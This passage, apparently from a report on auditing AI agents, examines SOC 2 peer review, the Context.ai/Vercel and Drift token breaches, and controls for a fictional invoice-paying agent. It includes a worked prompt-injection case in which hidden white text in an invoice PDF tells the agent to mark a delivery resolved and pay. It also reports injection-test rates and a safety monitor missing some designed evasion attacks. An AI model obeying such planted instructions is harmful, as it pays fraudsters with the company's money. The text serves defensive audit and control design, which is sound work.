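The AICPA has warned about SOC 2 reports marketed as "fast and easy". Software can gather a year of login records in minutes, so a fast audit is not necessarily a bad one. But an accountant still has to decide what the records mean, and a Type 2 report covering three months cannot be finished until those months are over.

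The AICPA also introduced measures on SOC 2 quality through peer review, starting in June 2026. In peer review, accountants from another firm examine an audit firm's procedures and a selection of its finished work. Unlike buyers, they can see the working papers and compare several clients' reports. If a firm had signed identical results for unrelated clients, a reviewer who opened two of those clients' files could quickly notice.

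The main weakness of peer review is timing. A firm normally has a review every three years, and a new firm's first review is due about 18 months after it joins the programme. A firm that signs 20 SOC 2 reports a month could issue 360 before its first review. The firm also generally chooses and pays its reviewer, which creates a smaller version of the conflict of interest that peer review should correct. The AICPA's programme oversees the reviewers, and a firm that fails may have to take corrective action or lose its place in the programme. That gives an established firm a strong reason to cooperate, but may not deter one that expects to close and reopen under another name.

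### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on what happens when the audited company no longer chooses and pays its auditor. Many industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on the experiment and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

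The researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could not pick their own. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever the readings were. Independent technical staff remeasured the same chimneys at a random selection of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the technical staff's.

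Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the second team found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they chose convenient numbers instead of measuring badly. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

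Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the heaviest polluters accounted for most of the reduction. Few audit studies can show that more truthful reports led to less of the harm the audit was meant to reduce.

The conflict of interest is much the same in SOC 2, so some of the remedy should work there too. Rechecking may even be easier, because a directory usually keeps its record of when an account closed, whereas a plant's emissions change daily. A second accountant could repeat the leaver test months later and should get the same answer. If somebody rechecked a random fifth of all SOC 2 reports, a firm that falsified ten would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked.

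The size of the effect in Gujarat does not carry over to SOC 2. Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant whose readings were too high, and the plants could not opt out of the audit. SOC 2 has no such regulator, and a supplier that dislikes its assigned auditor could offer customers an ISO 27001 certificate instead. The plants had to meet a numerical legal limit, whereas a SOC 2 auditor judges whether controls the supplier wrote are good enough. A second accountant can catch a false statement that IT closed 25 accounts on time, but two accountants may simply disagree about whether an AI agent needs permission to issue refunds.

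The researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment cannot show how well any one change would work alone. A central pool for SOC 2 would need an organisation to run it and make suppliers pay into it, and none has an obvious mandate to do either. Random rechecks need much less. The AICPA could add them to peer review and choose the reports itself soon after the auditor signs them, so that firms would not know in advance which files another accountant would open.

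## Context.ai and Vercel: a breach through an AI supplier's access tokens

On 19 April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, disclosed a breach. The attacker reached it through Context.ai, a supplier of AI agents that advertised a SOC 2 report and had probably used Delve's platform to get it. The breach could stem from an auditor inventing a result, or from an honest auditor not testing something they should have. Rechecking the report can reveal only the first problem.

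### From one computer to customers' secrets

Context.ai launched its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's agents prepared presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could let them act in other applications. To let an agent work in Google Workspace, a user agreed to a list of permissions on a Google page. Google then issued an OAuth token to the suite.

An application like this usually receives a short-lived access token and a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens for months. An agent that works while its user is away needs the refresh token, so the supplier stores it. A thief who copies both the refresh token and the application's credentials can do whatever the user allowed the application to do.

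In its *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai reported that an intruder entered its AWS environment in March and probably took some users' OAuth tokens. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over that employee's Google Workspace and then Vercel accounts, and used the latter to enter an internal environment. The attacker could then list and decrypt some customer environment variables. These are settings that an application reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and payment service keys.

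*The Vercel Breach* (2026), by the security company Trend Micro, first dated the start of the attack to June 2024, which would have given the attacker 22 months. Two days after the disclosure, Trend Micro corrected this to February 2026, a date from Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai*. Hudson Rock, which collects data stolen by malware, found that Lumma Stealer malware had infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who was downloading cheats for the game Roblox. The malware stole Google Workspace credentials and keys to several other services.

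Hudson Rock called it "highly probable" that the attacker got in this way, because its database contained no other such infection at Context.ai. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's statement among its sources, but that statement does not mention malware.

| Date in 2026 | Event | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| February | Malware takes credentials from a Context.ai employee's computer | Hudson Rock has the stolen data, but the link to the breach is only probable |
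| March | An intruder enters Context.ai's AWS environment | Context.ai confirmed the intrusion and considers the token theft likely |
| March or April | The attacker takes over the Vercel employee's Google account | Vercel confirmed the takeover without giving a date |
| 10 April | OpenAI warns a Vercel customer that a key has leaked | Only the customer's own account |
| 19 April | Vercel and Context.ai publish their statements | Confirmed |

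The customer who received OpenAI's warning said the key had never existed outside Vercel. If so, at least one secret was circulating nine days before Vercel told customers to replace theirs, although this does not show that Vercel knew of the leak then.

### The tokens Context.ai stored

The infected computer fell under Context.ai's SOC 2 examination. Before the breach became public, *Context Trust Center* listed antivirus settings, multi-factor authentication and access reviews among the company's controls. A competent auditor would have checked a sample of computers for antivirus software and might have found one without it. But malware often gets past antivirus software, and Lumma steals the browser cookies that show a user has already logged in, which can let an intruder bypass multi-factor authentication. The auditor would have learned more by asking what an intruder could access with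 one engineer's credentials.

Criterion CC6.1, on protecting systems and data, is broad enough to cover the stored tokens. The auditor could have listed every token in the database, matched the list to active users, and checked which people and programs could read the tokens, much as auditors test for former employees' accounts. However, SOC 2 does not specifically require this test. A supplier can instead write a control that says it encrypts tokens, and the auditor can confirm that encryption is on. Encryption gives little protection against an intruder who controls the software that decrypts the tokens. A routine SOC 2 test would therefore probably have missed the weakness, though an auditor who thought about stolen tokens could have found it quite easily.

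Context.ai also had a chance to limit the damage in March, when it detected the intruder. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut down the AWS environment. It did not learn until April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken OAuth tokens. Shutting down a supplier's servers does not cancel the tokens it holds, because Google still accepts them. If Context.ai had revoked every token when it found the intruder, the stolen one would have stopped working, though possibly too late to limit the damage. An auditor can test this part of a response plan by having the supplier revoke a test user's token and then checking that Google rejects it.

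There is good evidence that Context.ai used Delve. *Delve Customers* (2026), a list by the data company Extruct of 278 businesses with Delve trust pages, includes Context.ai. The list would be weak evidence alone because it has obvious errors, such as descriptions of websites that sell domain names. But Context.ai's trust page also opened with the same sentence as Delve's page about itself, apart from the company's name. Both pages listed a process for age verification and parental consent, an odd control for either business.

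None of this shows whether Accorp, the firm whose reports drew the strongest allegations, audited Context.ai. Context.ai does not name its auditor on its public pages, and nobody appears to have published the audit report. Context.ai very probably prepared for the audit on Delve's platform, but there is no public proof that the report was false.

Even an accurate report may not have covered the Office Suite. On a later trust page, *Security architecture*, Context.ai lists its SOC 2 report beside a different product, which runs entirely in customers' own infrastructure. In *The compliance program*, the company promises to announce each new or renewed audit in its update log. The entries from May to August 2026 in the *Context Trust & Safety Center* (2026) include a penetration test but no SOC 2 report. A customer who asked for the report that summer may therefore have received one covering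 a period before the breach, and would have had to check whether it covered the product on sale.

### An application Vercel had not bought

Google lets a company's administrators block outside applications or require approval before employees connect them. According to Context.ai, Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant broad permissions without approval. Context.ai had an interest in pointing to Vercel's part in the breach, but its account is consistent with Vercel's. Vercel was responsible for this control, and it advertises its own SOC 2 Type 2 report, which nobody appears to have accused of being false.

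Criterion CC9.2 requires a company to manage the risks from its vendors, but Context.ai says Vercel was not its customer. Vercel was instead a supplier to Context.ai, which used Vercel's hosting and listed Vercel as a subcontractor. Vercel could therefore have reviewed every company it paid without looking at Context.ai. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* describes the problem as a "definition gap" rather than a failure of procurement.

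An auditor who samples from the vendor list will miss unapproved applications, just as one who starts from request tickets will miss accounts created without a ticket. It is better to start from Google's list of the applications that employees have connected, which an administrator can open in a few minutes. If the list shows 300 applications and the company has approved 40 of them, the auditor can ask about the other 260, beginning with those that can read email or files. The auditor could also log in as an ordinary employee and try to connect a harmless test application with broad permissions. Either test would probably have exposed the weakness at Vercel, but an auditor would normally run them only if Vercel had written a control on connected applications.

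The evidence may also expire before the auditor arrives. Trend Micro notes that many Google Workspace plans keep records of OAuth activity for six months by default. An auditor examining a full year would have no such records for the first half unless the company had saved them elsewhere.

The attacker's move from the employee's accounts into Vercel's internal systems is harder to judge because the company has not published the details. Its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, referred to "a series of maneuvers". The relevant controls are least privilege and a separate login for internal tools, which Vercel's SOC 2 examination would normally cover. Outsiders don't know which permissions the employee had, so they can't tell whether a competent test would have found them excessive.

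Vercel has since begun introducing login sessions bound to a single device, as Zorz (2026) reported in November in *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*. This should make a login cookie useless to a thief who copies it to another computer, but it does not protect a Google token stored on a supplier's server.

### Which secrets the attacker could read

Vercel lets customers mark an environment variable as "sensitive", after which nobody can read its value back. None of the variables known to have leaked were marked sensitive, and Trend Micro concluded that the attacker apparently could not read those that were. The attacker had the same access in both cases, so a technical limit made the difference, rather than a policy or review.

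The protection was off by default, so a developer had to switch it on for each secret. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a customer with 50 projects could have up to 1,500 settings to check, and some were bound to remain unprotected. Since the breach, Vercel has promised "stronger defaults".

Encryption did not protect the non-sensitive variables. Vercel says the attacker decrypted them, which implies that they were stored in encrypted form. Such encryption protects against someone who steals a disk, but not against someone who can get the readable values through the system. An auditor's finding that Vercel encrypted its customers' data would have been correct but irrelevant to this attack.

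Vercel's customers were responsible for marking their secrets, so their own SOC 2 examinations were the natural place to test whether they had. An auditor could have exported the variable names from Vercel and looked for unmarked passwords and keys. Customers whose secrets had leaked also had to replace them at the services those secrets gave access to. Vercel warned that deleting a project was not enough, because a stolen database password works until someone changes it.

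Vercel has not said how many customers the breach affected. It first described them as a "limited subset" and later found a small number of more affected accounts. It also found other compromised customer accounts that it considers unrelated to the incident.

### The theft from Drift

Attackers had used much the same route on a larger scale in August 2025. Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, and many companies connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Salesloft, which makes sales software, had bought Drift the year before. According to The Record, investigators from the security firm Mandiant found that an attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it keeps code, from March to June 2025. The attacker later entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems.

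*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 8 and 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. The attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email feature and used them to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

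The theft may have affected more than 700 organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hackers steal data from Salesforce instances in widespread campaign* (2025). By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). The first figure probably includes companies that lost nothing important, and the second leaves out any affected companies that had not disclosed it.

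An ordinary access test might have caught the attacker early. While inside Salesloft's GitHub account, the attacker added a guest user. An auditor or manager who compared the list of GitHub users with the approvals while the guest was still there would have found a user without an approval. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into GitHub, so it is unclear whether an access test could have caught the initial entry.

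Salesloft has advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO 27001 certification, but its public statements don't make clear whether either covered Drift's AWS environment at the time. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers exploited no flaw in Salesforce itself, so Salesforce's own SOC reports could have been entirely accurate. The attackers used tokens that Salesforce's customers had authorised. Okta said an attempt to use a stolen token on its Salesforce account failed because the account accepted connections only from approved IP addresses.

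The attackers in both breaches could use the tokens directly, so they did not need prompt injection or a misbehaving AI model. The defences tested on AgentDojo would not have helped, because they restrict only what an agent does. Arcade, an agent security company, blames suppliers that store long-lived tokens with broad permissions. It has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, but the accounts from Context.ai and Vercel support it. Rauch suspected that AI had helped the attackers move quickly, but his only evidence was their speed and their knowledge of Vercel.

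In November, Arghire (2026) reported in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that hackers were still stealing access tokens for AI services, which let them run models on other companies' accounts.

### False reports and narrow reports

If a recheck confirms every result in a report but the attacker still got in, either the tests were too narrow or the attacker beat a control that usually works.

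Nothing public suggests that the auditors of Vercel or Salesloft invented results, so narrow testing is the likelier explanation in both cases, but nobody can confirm it without the reports. Context.ai's report could have been both false and narrow. Even if the Delve allegations are true of Context.ai, they would not show that a false report caused the breach. An honest audit might have led the company to protect its computers better or restrict access to its AWS environment, but it could also have left out the Office Suite or tested only whether the tokens were encrypted. Vercel also had no particular reason to read the SOC 2 report of a company it had not hired.

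Customers who don't want to rely on a narrow report have to ask for different tests. Before connecting an agent, a company could ask the supplier's auditor to check how many tokens the supplier holds, what each one allows, which staff and programs can read them, and how long it takes to revoke them all. Revocation time matters because a thief can keep using stolen tokens until the supplier revokes them.

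Better inventories would have helped Vercel more than Drift's customers. Vercel could have found Context.ai on Google's list and removed it. Most of Drift's customers had presumably bought the product deliberately, and many may have read Salesloft's SOC 2 report first. They needed instead to limit what the token could do. A chat agent that records new sales enquiries may need to create records in Salesforce but rarely needs to export the whole customer database.

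## An invoice-paying agent under a Section 404 audit: identity, permissions and reviews

Drift's customers lost data through tokens that gave a chat agent more access than it needed. A company can lose money in the same way through an agent that pays bills, and if the company is public, the agent's permissions also matter to its SOX auditor.

Suppose the manufacturer with $900 million of revenue, whose auditor treats errors above $10 million as material, uses an AI agent to process its supplier invoices. About 40,000 invoices arrive by email each year. The agent performs a three-way match, comparing each invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of the delivery. If all three agree and the invoice is for no more than $10,000, the agent releases the payment without human approval. If they disagree, it can write to the supplier or the warehouse and then mark the difference as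 resolved. It passes larger invoices to a clerk with its match attached.

About 38,000 of the invoices are for $10,000 or less. They cover things like couriers and spare parts, and total about $10 million a year. The other 2,000 total about $200 million. The company is fictional, but the agent's job is ordinary. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) uses a three-way match as its example of what a single agent does.

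Some security agencies would advise against this arrangement. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with US, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The risk of letting an agent make $10,000 payments depends largely on how many it can make.

### Deciding whether the agent is in scope

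The auditor looks at the accounts before the agent. Supplier invoices feed inventory, expenses and accounts payable, which is the total the company owes its suppliers. Invoices total $210 million a year, so all three are probably significant accounts. If the agent accepts an invoice for goods that never came, the company records a purchase that didn't happen. If the agent leaves a genuine invoice in a queue over the year end, the company's recorded debts will be too low.

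The agent's importance to the audit depends on both the payments it releases and the invoices it matches for the clerks. The payments total about $10 million a year, so nearly all of them would have to be wrong before the error became material. The agent also matches the other $200 million of invoices, and its importance there depends on what the clerks do with the match.

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) offers a way to decide, based on whether the company relies on the agent's match or checks it independently. The company relies on the match for the 38,000 small invoices, because no person checks them. Whatever the procedure manual calls the clerk's step for large invoices, the company also relies on the match there if the clerk approves on seeing a green tick, rather than comparing the invoice with the order and the delivery record.

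COSO's example of non-reliance includes a control owner who repeats the match for only a sample of items. Rechecking 50 of the 2,000 large invoices gives a clerk some evidence of the agent's accuracy, but the company still depends on the agent for the other 1,950, worth about $195 million. An auditor would be wise to treat that as reliance. The company then has to document the agent's instructions, configuration and model version, explain how it chose samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control.

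COSO also sorts the uses of generative AI into eight capability types, which help the auditor list what could go wrong. The invoice agent fits all eight types to some degree, although its supplier would probably describe it only as invoice matching.

| Capability type | What the invoice agent does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reads amounts and order numbers from PDFs | It misreads a decimal point |
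| Data transformation and integration | Converts units and currencies | It counts a box of 12 as one item |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matches invoices to orders and deliveries | It posts the same invoice twice |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Chases missing documents and releases payments | It pays before the goods arrive |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Decides whether an explanation settles a difference | It accepts a price rise that nobody agreed to |
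| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Flags possible duplicates | It misses a duplicate with a new invoice number |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Looks up payment terms in contracts | It uses an expired contract |
| Human–AI collaboration | Answers clerks' questions about invoices | It gives a confident but wrong answer |

COSO lists matching supplier invoices as an example of automated transaction processing. A company that assessed the agent only for that capability would overlook its power to settle differences and release money, which carries most of the risk. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) warns against assessing only one capability and notes that some problems, such as handoff errors, appear only when someone looks at the whole process. It also stresses that COSO issued guidance, not a new framework or a set of required controls. The manufacturer may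 therefore depart from the guidance, but it will have to give the auditor another reason to trust the match.

Once the agent is in scope, the auditor also has to consider whatever could change its behaviour. Principle 11 of COSO's framework concerns general controls over technology. The new guidance applies it to AI by treating models and their settings like any other IT asset, with restricted access and documented approval of changes. For this agent, the assets to control would include the model, the standing instructions, the $10,000 limit and the connections to email and the ERP system. BDO would add the data pipelines that feed the model and the orchestration software that coordinates the work.

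The $10,000 limit needs particular care because an administrator who can raise it to $100,000 alone has more power over the company's cash than most people in the finance department. In one of COSO's examples, a reconciliation agent posts entries automatically when its confidence is above a set threshold, and several people have to approve any change to that threshold.

If the agent came with the ERP system, the supplier operates some of these controls, and the auditor would normally look for them in the supplier's SOC 1 report. KPMG cautions that a standard SOC 1 report may not cover the risks of agents, and that AI certifications generally don't address the IT risks that matter for financial reporting. The manufacturer's own staff would have to address any of these risks that the report leaves out.

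### Three ways to give the agent access

COSO says every AI tool should have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is responsible for its results. If the agent pays a supplier $9,640 at 2:14 a.m., the way it logged in determines whether anyone can trace the payment to that owner.

| How the agent logs in | Entry in the payment log | What an investigator still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
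| A clerk's login | "D. Novak released $9,640" | Whether Novak or the agent did it |
| A shared service account | "FIN_BATCH released $9,640" | Which program did it |
| Its own identity | "Invoice agent 1 (owner: M. Osei) released $9,640 under authority expiring 30 June" | Why the agent accepted the invoice |

Giving the agent a clerk's login is quickest, because the clerk already has the permissions it needs. But the agent also gets the clerk's other permissions, perhaps including approving invoices above $10,000. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that this practice undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they can't credibly deny it. The clerk could blame the agent for a payment, truthfully or not. When the clerk leaves, IT must either stop the payments or leave a former employee's login open.

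A shared service account at least separates software from people. But if the agent shares the account with the nightly bank import and a reporting tool, the account needs the permissions of all three programs. If the account also uses a fixed API key, the payment may not have come from any of them, because any person or program that obtains the key can use it.

Giving the agent its own identity takes more work. The company registers the agent, names Osei, the accounts payable manager, as its owner, and records what Osei has delegated to it. At the start of each run, the agent proves its identity with a cryptographic key and receives a token that lasts perhaps 15 minutes. The ERP system checks the token on every request.

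OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the tokens stolen from Context.ai, already supports much of this. One extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token grant a specific permission, such as releasing payments of up to $10,000 to approved suppliers, instead of a general right to make payments. Another extension ties the token to a key the agent holds, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

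Osei's delegation should expire too, for instance every quarter. In many access reviews, a permission stays in place unless a manager removes it. An expiring delegation ends unless Osei renews it, so a forgotten agent loses its access. Osei may still renew the delegation every quarter without reviewing it. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises companies to compare their register of agents periodically with the agents running, and to deny access to any unregistered ones. An auditor could use the same comparison to get a complete list of agents.

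The log should also show who asked the agent to act. A junior buyer who isn't allowed to release payments could ask the agent to release one, and an ERP system that checks only the agent's permissions would allow the payment. Security specialists call an agent in this position a "confused deputy". The ERP system can prevent this by allowing only actions that both the buyer and the agent are permitted to take.

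Much of this is still unsettled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, sought public comment on how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to tie those actions to a person's authorisation. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper. In November, the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), had a summary of the comments and still invited more. NIST plans a practical guide, but auditors do not yet have one to test an agent's identity against.

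### Two agents and a supplier's bank account

Even agents with their own identities can together complete a transaction that the company would never leave to one person. Suppose the manufacturer adds a second agent to maintain the supplier file, which holds names, addresses and bank details. Under the segregation-of-duties matrix, no single user may both edit bank details and release payments. Each agent has only one of these permissions, so the governance software reports no conflict.

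A fraudster then writes in the name of a real supplier of steel brackets, saying that the firm has changed banks. The supplier agent accepts the letter and updates the bank details. Two days later, the real supplier sends an invoice for $8,700. The brackets were ordered and have arrived, so the invoice agent's match is correct, but the money goes to the fraudster's account.

Two clerks could make the same mistake, so careful companies phone a supplier, on a number they already have, before changing its bank details. Segregation of duties mainly guards against a dishonest employee, who would need a colleague's help to both redirect and release a payment. Agents can weaken that protection too, because a developer who can edit both agents' instructions controls the whole transaction, even though neither agent has conflicting permissions.

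Two agents are also less independent than two clerks. KPMG points out that a flaw in a shared model can affect every agent that uses it, so text that misleads one may well mislead the other. An agent may also accept another agent's wrong output because its task doesn't include checking that output.

*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a longer chain. Both authors work at the accounting firm PwC, which sells advice on the subject, and their example names no company and reads like an illustration. Agents in four systems handle sales, revenue, purchasing and sales commissions. Every access review passes, and nobody notices a problem for nine months. An internal audit then finds 87 cases in which the company paid more in commission than it earned on the deal. Nobody conceals anything, so the problem is less a conflict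 of duties than a missing check on whether deals were profitable. As in the previous case, though, the cause is that each system's controls covered only its own step.

The manufacturer can keep its matrix if it counts agents as one user when they pass work to each other or when the same person can edit their instructions. It should then check each group's combined permissions for conflicts. The supplier and invoice agents would fail this check. COSO also recommends separating the people who configure an AI system from those who approve or review its output, so the developer should not check the payments.

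Having different developers would not have stopped the forged letter. To guard against such a forgery, the payment program could hold every payment to a recently changed bank account until a person has phoned the supplier. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests requiring several agents to agree on moderate-stakes actions, and adding a person for high-stakes ones. Requiring agents to agree would help little here if they all read the same letter.

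### An access review that passes

At the end of the quarter, Osei reviews the invoice agent's permissions. It can read invoices, orders and delivery records, resolve differences, and release payments of up to $10,000. Osei knows the agent uses all of these permissions, confirms them and signs the form. Most auditors would accept this review as properly performed.

The next morning, a small supplier that the company approved years ago sends an invoice for $9,800 of machine parts it never delivered. The PDF contains white text on a white background, with a statement that the warehouse confirmed the delivery by phone and instructions for the agent to mark the difference as resolved. If the prompt injection works, the agent marks it as resolved and releases the money. It uses only permissions that Osei approved, and the log shows the right agent, a valid token and an amount under the limit.

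The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case, in which an attacker misuses a procurement agent's excessive permissions and detection is delayed because the audit logs look legitimate. An access review compares an agent's permissions with its job, so it doesn't check how the agent uses them, which is what prompt injection changes. Osei could have asked why the agent may settle a missing delivery by itself. But that question concerns the design of the payment process, and the review form lists this permission as only one line among several.

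Prompt injection has become harder against some models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests of coding tools that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company. The company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models when an automated check reviewed the models' actions, and an average of 0.09% succeeded without the check. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with a comparable check and 19.03% without it.

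The tests covered coding tools in July 2026, not invoice agents, and OpenAI has since changed its check. No successes in 720 attempts is a very good result, but the true rate could still be a few in a thousand. A dishonest supplier can also keep trying, and at a success rate of 5.83%, twelve independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one payment.

The manufacturer can close this route by having a fixed program, rather than the model, decide whether to release the payment. The program would look for the delivery in the warehouse system and block the payment if there is none, whatever the agent concludes. In experiments on AgentDojo, checks of this kind, which run outside the model, stopped most attacks. The agent would still read untidy PDFs and chase missing documents, and a person would settle the remaining differences. Once the agent has read the figures from the PDF,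 comparing them does not require a language model. COSO similarly advises companies to ask whether conventional automation would be more reliable before they choose generative AI.

### The most the agent could pay out

With 250 working days in a year, 40,000 invoices make 160 a day. If every invoice on one day led to a false payment at the limit, the company would lose:

*160 payments × $10,000 = $1.6 million*

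The small invoices on an ordinary day total only about $40,000, so the agent could pay out 40 times what its work requires. It could exceed even $1.6 million by making more payments than normal, because the limit applies to the size of each payment, not the number of payments. A hijacked agent that released 500 payments overnight could cost the company $5 million.

Suppose the company also sets a daily cap of $50,000. The payment program adds up what the agent has released since midnight and holds any payment that would push the total over the cap until a person reviews it.

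| Limits on the agent | Maximum in one day | Maximum in 21 working days | Working days until the total exceeds $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per payment, at 160 payments a day | $1.6 million | $33.6 million | 7 |
| The same, with a $50,000 daily cap | $50,000 | $1.05 million | 201 |

A quarterly access review changes neither figure unless Osei uses it to lower the payment limit or remove a permission.

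In practice, a thief could steal less than $50,000 under the cap. If genuine payments take up $40,000, only $10,000 remains. To steal more, the thief would have to displace payments to real suppliers, who would soon complain about not being paid.

Without the cap, false payments could become material in less than two weeks, so the SOX auditor has good reason to examine how quickly somebody would notice them. If the company would reliably notice within a day, the loss at normal volume would be limited to $1.6 million, well below the $10 million threshold. The auditor could then reasonably give a clean opinion on internal control, though the company's treasurer might still want the cap.

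The cap should be set outside the model, in the payment program or at the bank, where the agent's account cannot change it, and two people should have to approve any increase. The same cap should cover all the company's payment agents together, because some agents can create sub-agents, and ten sub-agents with separate caps could pay out $500,000 a day.

The cap will also delay some genuine payments. If small invoices reach $90,000 on the last day of the month, $40,000 of them will have to wait for a person. When that happens often, somebody will suggest permanently raising the cap to $200,000. COSO lists "threshold creep" among the risks of automated transaction processing. Raising the cap only for the last few days of each month would solve the problem with less exposure.

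### Human approval

The company could instead have a clerk approve every payment. Checking the order and delivery record for 160 invoices, at five minutes each, would take more than 13 hours, while approving them unchecked, at ten seconds each, would take less than half an hour. The company bought the agent to avoid that work, so the clerk will be under pressure to approve payments without checking them.

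Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. NIST calls it "consent fatigue" and compares it to an attack on multi-factor authentication in which an intruder sends login requests to a user's phone until the user accepts one.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to figures the company has published. This rate alone doesn't show whether they review requests carefully, because most requests are probably harmless and a perfect reviewer might approve just as many. A controlled study provides better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and included one clearly dangerous command among the requests in each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only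 about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published the study to support its decision to replace most of these approvals with the automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment, with nothing of their own to lose. A clerk who is responsible for the company's money might do better, but would have reviewed more than 50 requests well before the end of the day. If the clerk caught 13.6% of false payments, approval would cut the loss on the worst day from $1.6 million to about $1.38 million. The $50,000 cap would cut the loss far more and would work equally well all day.

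People look more closely at some requests than at others. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Many of the rejections are probably unrelated to safety, since a user may want something different. Still, the rejection rate is some evidence that people read what they approve when the decision is large enough to matter to them.

The manufacturer could therefore ask its clerks to approve fewer things. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends matching the amount of human involvement to the risk of each use. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when the agent needs approval. A clerk might approve new suppliers, changes to bank details and payments above the cap. If there were eight such cases a day, the clerk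 could spend ten minutes on each, long enough to phone the supplier, and finish in 80 minutes.

A second AI model could check the remaining payments. It would probably catch more than a tired clerk, but it can miss things too. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to get past Anthropic's automated check, the check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. The manufacturer would still need the cap for payments the second model wrongly let through.

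The company can also measure its clerks, much as Anthropic measured its testers, by occasionally placing a false invoice in the approval queue with the payment blocked in advance. If the clerks had stopped 18 of the last 20, the auditor would have some evidence that they read what they approve.

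## The same agent under test: changes, samples and logs

The clerks see only about eight cases a day, so the auditor needs other evidence that the agent handles the rest of the invoices correctly. An auditor can often test ordinary software once and rely on the result for years, but an AI agent doesn't meet the conditions for that.

### Testing a program once

Suppose the manufacturer's ERP system did the three-way match itself, under a fixed rule that blocks any invoice more than 2% above the order. The consulting firm Protiviti (2022) describes how to test such a match. The tester reads the tolerance in the system's settings, then simulates one transaction that should pass and one that should fail. Here, those could be invoices 1% and 3% over the order. The program makes the same comparison every time, so these two invoices are reasonable evidence of how it handles the other 40,000.

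In later years the auditor may not have to repeat even these two tests. The PCAOB allows a strategy called benchmarking, in which the first test becomes a baseline. The auditor may conclude that the control still works if continued testing shows that the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective, and if the auditor verifies that the control has not changed since the baseline.

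The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, which was issued in 2004 and later replaced, gives an example of how an auditor can check that a program hasn't changed. A company's software assigns incoming payments to customers' accounts. The auditor identifies the program files that do this and finds the date each was compiled, or turned into a form the computer can run. If the dates match the original installation, nobody has replaced the program since.

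A control can also stop working without anyone changing it. COSO describes an AI process that recorded expected expenses based on the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process missed the monthly expense. Ordinary programs have the same weakness, so the PCAOB expects auditors to renew the baseline from time to time.

### Why the agent needs repeated tests

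The agent may not treat the same invoice the same way twice. If it resolves a certain kind of discrepancy correctly 95% of the time, it will probably pass a single test and then get about five of the next hundred wrong. Developers can reduce the variation by making the model always choose its most likely next word, but small differences in how busy servers do the calculation can still change an answer.

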